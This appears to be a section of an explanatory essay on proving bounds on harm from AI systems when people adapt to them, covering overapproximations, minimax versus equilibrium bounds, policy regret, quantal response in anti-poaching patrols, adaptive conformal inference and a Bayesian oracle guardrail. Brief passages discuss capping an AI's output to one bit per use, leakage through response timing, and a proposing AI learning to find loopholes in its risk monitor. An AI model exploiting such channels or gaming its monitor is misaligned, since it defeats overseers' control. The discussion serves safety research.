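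*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee needs a sound overapproximation rather than an exact model, meaning a model that includes everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to neural-network controllers in two standard test problems, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum. The controllers can suffer random faults, such as an action that fails to execute. There are infinitely many starting states, so Bacci and Parker group them into boxes. For each box and action, they calculate another box that contains everywhere the system could go next. They prove that the highest failure probability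 in this simplified model is never lower than the true one. If the bound is too high to be useful, they can divide the boxes and calculate again.

Their method shows that sound approximations are possible for small physical systems whose laws of motion are known. Biology is much harder. The reply to critics proposes screening a virus by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. Under this proposal, a virus with no such protein counts as unable to infect people, so nobody has to simulate the whole body. According to the reply, the same test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test is sound only if its list of ways into the cell is complete, since a missing entry would create the same problem as the forgotten gate.

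In the comments under the reply, a co-author of two papers on provable safety describes a way to avoid predicting the effects of DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a checking system would stop AI systems from making any others. The guarantee would cover the behaviour of the machine that makes DNA, which engineers understand much better than the human body. But it would still depend on the board's judgement about each sequence.

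Another commenter calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative approximations are feasible, and asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers. The commenter supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but says this would be pointless for anyone who believed in a guarantee. That last criticism seems too strong, because a guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and monitoring can check whether they still hold.

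A third commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One suggested answer is to limit how much an AI can say. The reply had already proposed accepting an AI's solution only if a proof shows that it is the unique correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, so each use would convey at most one bit. Twenty uses would allow at most about a million different combinations of answers and refusals, however clever the AI was. But nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive, and information can also leak through other channels, such as how long the AI takes to answer.

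In their reply, the defenders concede that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes individual differences average out. Averages are reliable when people act more or less independently, but much less so when everyone is reacting to the same AI system, as when drivers follow the same routing app onto the same road. The approach is therefore most convincing where physical limits or access controls restrict what people can do, however they react.

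### Why an equilibrium prediction is weaker

A developer could get a lower estimate of harm by predicting that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium value equals the minimax value, but in other games it can be far from what a player can guarantee.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a stag hunt in which a player and a coalition can each choose whether to cooperate. The player receives 2 if it doesn't cooperate, whatever the coalition does. If it cooperates, it receives 6 when the whole coalition does too, 4 when half of it does and 0 when none of it does. The player receives 6 in the best of the game's three equilibria, where everyone cooperates, and 2 on average in the other two.

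PRISM-games can look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, in which the player here receives 6. But if the player cooperates and the coalition doesn't, the player receives nothing. This can happen even if the coalition is rational, because it may expect a different equilibrium. The player can guarantee only 2, by not cooperating, but that guarantee holds even if the coalition makes mistakes or has unexpected goals.

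Even when there is only one equilibrium, the prediction depends on knowing what everyone wants and assumes that they all pursue it competently. He and Parker also show that when the model gives only ranges for the transition probabilities, there may be no set of strategies that remains an equilibrium for every probability in those ranges, even if each particular choice of probabilities has an equilibrium. But a minimax value always exists in the zero-sum games they study.

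In the two-gate example, the equilibrium prediction can be the same for a safer policy and a more dangerous one. A rational intruder who loses as much by being caught as he gains by getting in is predicted not to try, whether A is guarded on 90% of days or on two-thirds of days. But if the prediction is wrong and the intruder doesn't care about being caught, he gets in 45% of the time under the 90% policy and 33% of the time under the two-thirds policy.

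## Bounds that assume limits on how others adapt

A minimax bound holds even if other people change their behaviour overnight, never forget what the AI system has done and always find the most harmful reply. Most people can't do all of this. If a developer can show that people adapt slowly, forget or make mistakes, a tighter bound on harm may be possible. But the developer then has to measure these limits, and the bound can fail if someone exceeds them.

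### Limited speed

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing harm today, and people's behaviour around it is changing gradually. Total variation measures the size of such changes. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the distribution of a day's events moves by at most d per day in total variation, the probability of harm can't rise by more than d per day either. If it is p today, then after t days it is at most

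p + td

For example, if p is 0.1%, d is 0.05% and a regulator allows a daily risk of 1%, the system is certain to stay within the limit for 18 days. If the regulator instead limits the total risk over the deployment to 1%, the system could reach that limit after five days, because 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.

Finding d is the difficult part. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe an earlier method that keeps prediction sets valid after any shift up to a chosen size, but they point out that its users have no data to estimate the shift's size. Even with fresh data every day, small changes in the rate of a rare event are hard to detect. Telling a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.15% with 95% confidence takes about 54,000 trials.

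Past data also show only how fast people have changed so far. A video explaining how to make a robotaxi stop could reach most drivers in a city overnight, and Swedish traffic switched sides of the road in a single day.

A limit on speed is more credible if something enforces it. Suppose the system deals with one randomly chosen customer a day, and the developer releases a new feature to another 1 in 2,000 customers each day. If customers don't react before they get the feature, and change their behavior only once after getting it, d is at most 0.05%, however badly they react. If the system deals with 100 customers a day, the change in a day's events could be up to 100 times as large, so d and p must cover the same period and number of people.

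### Limited memory

Drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi that always yields might never have cut in front of a bolder car. Ordinary regret, the measure behind the no-regret algorithms described earlier, ignores this because it judges the best fixed action against what other people actually did. Always yielding can therefore seem like the right choice, because a bolder car would have crashed into the drivers who cut in. Policy regret compares the system's total loss with what it would have been if the system had taken the fixed action from the start and others had reacted to that.

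*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking others until every alternative looks equally bad. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

Arora and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. An algorithm with two possible actions must choose one of them in the first round with a probability of at least one half. An adversary who knows which action this is can impose the maximum loss in every later round if the algorithm starts with it, and no loss otherwise. The algorithm then loses at least half the maximum on average in those rounds, although it would have lost nothing by starting with the other action. Its ordinary regret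 is zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its losses.

An algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. It repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than m, so only the first m rounds of the block still reflect its earlier actions, and then learns from the average loss over the block. With a fixed number of actions to choose from, policy regret is at most roughly T^(2/3) after T rounds. The bound on average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

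Suppose a city chooses between two traffic policies every day, and drivers remember the last seven days. With the best block length, about 59 days, the formula of Arora and colleagues limits the average excess loss after 10,000 days to 0.36, where the worst possible loss is 1. That is a weak guarantee after 27 years. Two trading programs that interact every second and have a seven-second memory would reach the same guarantee in under three hours.

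To use this result, a developer has to find out how long an action keeps affecting other people. The effect may last longer than the deployment, for example if a city permanently bans robotaxis after one crash.

### Well-meaning partners

Other people can make learning impossible without being hostile. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob, who share a goal. They can succeed in two ways, each worth 2 per round, but only if both choose the same one. Bob expects Alice to choose a particular one, and if she ever tries the other, he switches permanently to a safe option worth 1. If Alice doesn't know which one Bob expects, the most she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, by choosing at random, because she can't undo a wrong choice once she learns it was wrong.

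Loftin and Oliehoek then consider a forgiving Bob. Whatever Alice has done before, if she sticks to one action from now on, her long-run average payoff will be the same as if she had always used it. They prove that even then, no learning algorithm can match the best fixed action against every forgiving partner. In a game with ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, for any algorithm there is a forgiving partner that keeps its average payoff almost 0.32 or more below that of the best fixed action.

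If Alice eventually stops exploring, she may settle on an action just before Bob would have started to cooperate on a different one. If she keeps exploring, Bob can always wait slightly longer before cooperating than she is willing to stay with an action. This Bob is contrived, since he has to know Alice's algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could carry out his strategy.

But an ordinary learner can cause a similar problem. In "fictitious play", a player gives the best reply to the average of the other player's past actions. If Alice changes her action after 1,000 rounds, Bob won't change his until she has used the new one for more than 1,000 rounds. If drivers gave equal weight to everything they had seen a car do over three years, they might need to see three more years of firmer driving before they stopped expecting it to yield. A three-month trial of the firmer driving would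 mostly measure their reaction to the car's old behavior.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people adapt only in ways that make sense given what they believe, rather than that they forget. For example, Bob might use the simplest of the strategies that serve him best. If he were sure from the start what Alice would do, he would have no reason to prepare the permanent switch. They leave open how to build a learning algorithm with a guarantee under this assumption.

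### Limited rationality and resources

Intruders also make mistakes. Quantal response is a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If option j is worth U_j to an attacker, the probability of choosing it is

exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k)

where the sum runs over all the options. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses completely at random. As λ grows, the choice approaches a best response.

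At the two gates, suppose the value of each gate to the intruder is the chance of getting in there. If λ is 1, the best policy is to guard A on about 89% of days. The intruder then has an 11% chance at A and a 44.5% chance at B, but tries B only 58% of the time, so harm is 30.5%. This is less than three percentage points below the minimax value of one third. If the intruder instead always chooses the better gate, harm rises to 44.5%. For a more competent intruder, with a λ of 5, the best policy reduces harm only to 32.8%.

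In that example, the cleverest intruder is the most dangerous because his gain is the defender's loss, but this isn't true in every game. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) models a computer network whose defender places decoys and whose attacker values the machines differently from the defender. The attacker who harmed the defender most was moderately confused, with λ near 0.5, so assuming a perfectly rational attacker in such a game does not cover the worst case.

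They also compared decoy placements designed for a quantal attacker with placements designed for a perfectly rational one. The quantal placements did better in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker's rationality, and across 25 settings of the game, with gains of 46% to 175%. The two kinds of placement were often nearly identical, and most of the difference came from ties, because the classical calculation assumes that an attacker facing equally attractive targets picks the one the defender would prefer. In one version of the network, nine targets tied, with payoffs to the defender between −63.1 and −91.7. The classical calculation used the best of these payoffs and so overstated the network's security by about 17 points. All the attackers were simulated, so the results don't show which model fits real attackers.

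#### Patrols against poachers

According to Rahman and colleagues, quantal response was first used in the field for security in PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol program. In 2014, researchers introduced PAWS, a version for wildlife parks that replaced each target's value with a subjective value estimated from behaviour. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) reports that later researchers found this model brittle in practice and got more accurate predictions from a collection of decision trees.

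Early field tests took place in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In one, rangers went to 27 areas over eight months, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues consider an earlier one-month test inconclusive because it had no control group. They ran larger tests in Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Their models predicted high, medium or low risk for areas that rangers had rarely visited, and the rangers didn't know the predictions. The table shows the number of square-kilometre cells where rangers found signs of poaching, totalled over the two trials in each park.

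| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls | Srepok |
|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 cells (43%) | 21 of 64 cells (33%) |
| Medium | 12 of 55 cells (22%) | 7 of 65 cells (11%) |
| Low | 3 of 23 cells (13%) | None |

The Srepok results are more convincing because rangers there walked similar distances per cell in high-risk and low-risk areas. In Murchison Falls, they walked about twice as far per cell in high-risk areas as in low-risk ones, which gave them more chance of finding snares in the high-risk areas.

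These tests support forecasts based on past poaching. They don't test quantal response, because the models were decision trees and Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Nor do they show what happens after poachers notice the new patrols.

In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) looked for that reaction in patrol records from the two Ugandan parks between 2010 and 2016. Where rangers had patrolled more in one period, they were less likely to find poaching in the next, after adjusting for how much they patrolled in the later period. An increase of one standard deviation in past patrols lowered the odds by 4% to 26%, depending on the park and the lengths of the periods. The paper gives no margins of error for these estimates.

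Poachers seem to have moved to nearby cells instead of leaving the park. The 2020 paper inferred this from past finds in neighbouring cells, which could mean that poachers were already working across a wider area. But *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) found the same pattern using data on patrols in neighbouring cells. A park that judged a new patrol only by the cells it covered would overestimate the benefit.

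Developers can also use a behavioural model without trusting it completely. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes MATCH, a method that limits how much the defender loses if an attacker deviates from the predicted best choice. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that MATCH can outperform quantal methods whose parameters are wrong. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) combines a learned model of poachers with robust patrol planning, but tests this combination only on datasets.

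#### Attackers with limited resources

A bound can also assume that attackers have limited money or computing power. This limit may not last, because one attacker can run the search and share the result. For example, people can use the ring attack on KataGo without repeating the computation that found it.

### Limits on averages

A developer can also avoid assumptions about other people altogether by guaranteeing only an average. Gibbs and Candès do this for prediction ranges with a method called adaptive conformal inference. Suppose an app wants 10% of its ranges to miss the true travel time. It starts with ranges designed to miss 10% of the time and changes that setting after each trip:

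α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the 10% target, α_t is the current setting, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the app reacts. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the setting by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.05 points.

The long-run miss rate provably approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, including outcomes from people who react to the ranges. The proof works because the setting can't keep falling. Once it goes below zero, the app gives an unlimited range, which can't miss. After T predictions, the miss rate is within 181/T of the target, or within about 1.8 percentage points after 10,000. Through the 2008 financial crisis, the method's ranges for the stock volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae kept close to 90% coverage, while those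 from a version with a fixed setting did not.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual ones because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The misses can come all at once. An adversary who made outcomes match the predictions exactly for about 1,800 trips could raise the setting from 10% to nearly 100%, which would make the ranges very narrow. They could then cause about 220 misses in a row without violating the guarantee.

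This may be acceptable for late deliveries, where customers can be compensated and the app can learn from each error. But it doesn't help if a single failure is irreversible. If a power-grid controller causes a fatal blackout on its third day, thousands of good days afterwards won't undo the deaths.

### The most cautious plausible theory

When harm is irreversible, a system needs to judge each action before taking it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. The method assumes that the true theory is among those being considered. If an action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm under every one of these theories, the true chance is also at most 1%.

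If the committee included every conceivable theory, it would reject almost everything. The method therefore removes theories that the evidence has made implausible. It ranks the theories by posterior probability, which combines how plausible each one was beforehand with how well it predicted the observations. A theory stays if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

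| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers stay gentle | 90% | 0.1% |
| Drivers slowly exploit the car | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Drivers have found a dangerous trick | 0.1% | 20% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 0.16% chance of harm. With an α of 1%, the method removes the last theory, and the bound is 0.5%. With an α of 1 in 20,000, the method keeps it, and the bound is 20%.

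The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000. There is then at least a 95% chance that the method never removes the true theory, and so that its bounds hold at every step, however long the system runs.

This result doesn't require independent data. Each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so it can describe people who learn from the AI, remember it for years or change suddenly. The bound therefore allows, in principle, for an environment that reacts to the AI, with no limit on how fast it changes or how long past events affect it.

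But the true theory must be on a countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and have a prior probability above zero. This is hard to satisfy if people reason about the AI while it reasons about them. Loftin and Oliehoek describe the circularity in similar Bayesian approaches, where Alice must consider Bob's actual beliefs about her possible, but those beliefs depend on her own. If the list leaves out how people really react, the bound can fail as it did at the forgotten gate. A theory also gives no probabilities for the results of actions that the system's policy never takes.

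Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on an agent choosing between ten options, where a payoff above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. The options didn't react to the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guardrail would work with people who adapt.

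The guardrail estimates harm while the system is running and ends the run if it rejects every proposed action. A developer can therefore promise before release that the system will stop when the risk seems too high, but cannot promise how long it will stay useful. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this excess caution. They also ask how to prevent the AI that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate, which would make it one of the adversaries.

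### Designing systems that are harder to exploit

Developers can create some of these limits. A monitor with a fallback makes the bound depend less on slow change. In the 18-day example, suppose a weekly check either confirms that the daily risk is back to 0.1% or switches the system to its fallback. The daily risk then never exceeds 0.45%, as long as d is correct for one week at a time.

Restricting what others can observe slows their learning. In Queen Elizabeth park, only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations were direct sightings of poachers, so poachers probably saw rangers just as rarely. Xu and colleagues suggest that poachers mostly notice patrols when their snares disappear, and in most of their comparisons, past finds of poaching did deter poaching more than past patrols. In the network modelled by Rahman and colleagues, the attacker knows how often the defender places a decoy on each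 machine but not where the decoys are now. This secrecy lasts only while attackers can't test the system privately.

Randomisation can also make small manipulations less worthwhile. If a bank approves everyone with a score of at least 600, an applicant who raises a score from 599 to 601 goes from certain rejection to certain approval. If the bank instead picks a random cutoff for each applicant, uniformly between 550 and 650, the same change raises the chance of approval by only two percentage points. The drawback is that the bank rejects some applicants it would otherwise have approved.

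Manipulation costs have a similar effect. In the credit simulation described earlier, where the penalty grew with the square of the change, doubling the penalty would halve how far applicants shifted their features. A bank could raise the cost by requiring documents that are hard to fake. The limit is only as accurate as the cost estimate, and a criminal group that forges documents in bulk may pay much less per application than an ordinary borrower.

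The most durable limits come from machinery, because engineers can test it and it doesn't learn about the AI. A developer can make precise assumptions about the machine and loose ones about people. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If people run no faster than 5 metres per second, the robot will stop before anyone reaches it, as long as it begins to react when they are just over 3 metres away. This holds whether people are careless, curious or trying to cause a collision. But people who learn the rule can stop the robot whenever they like by walking towards it.
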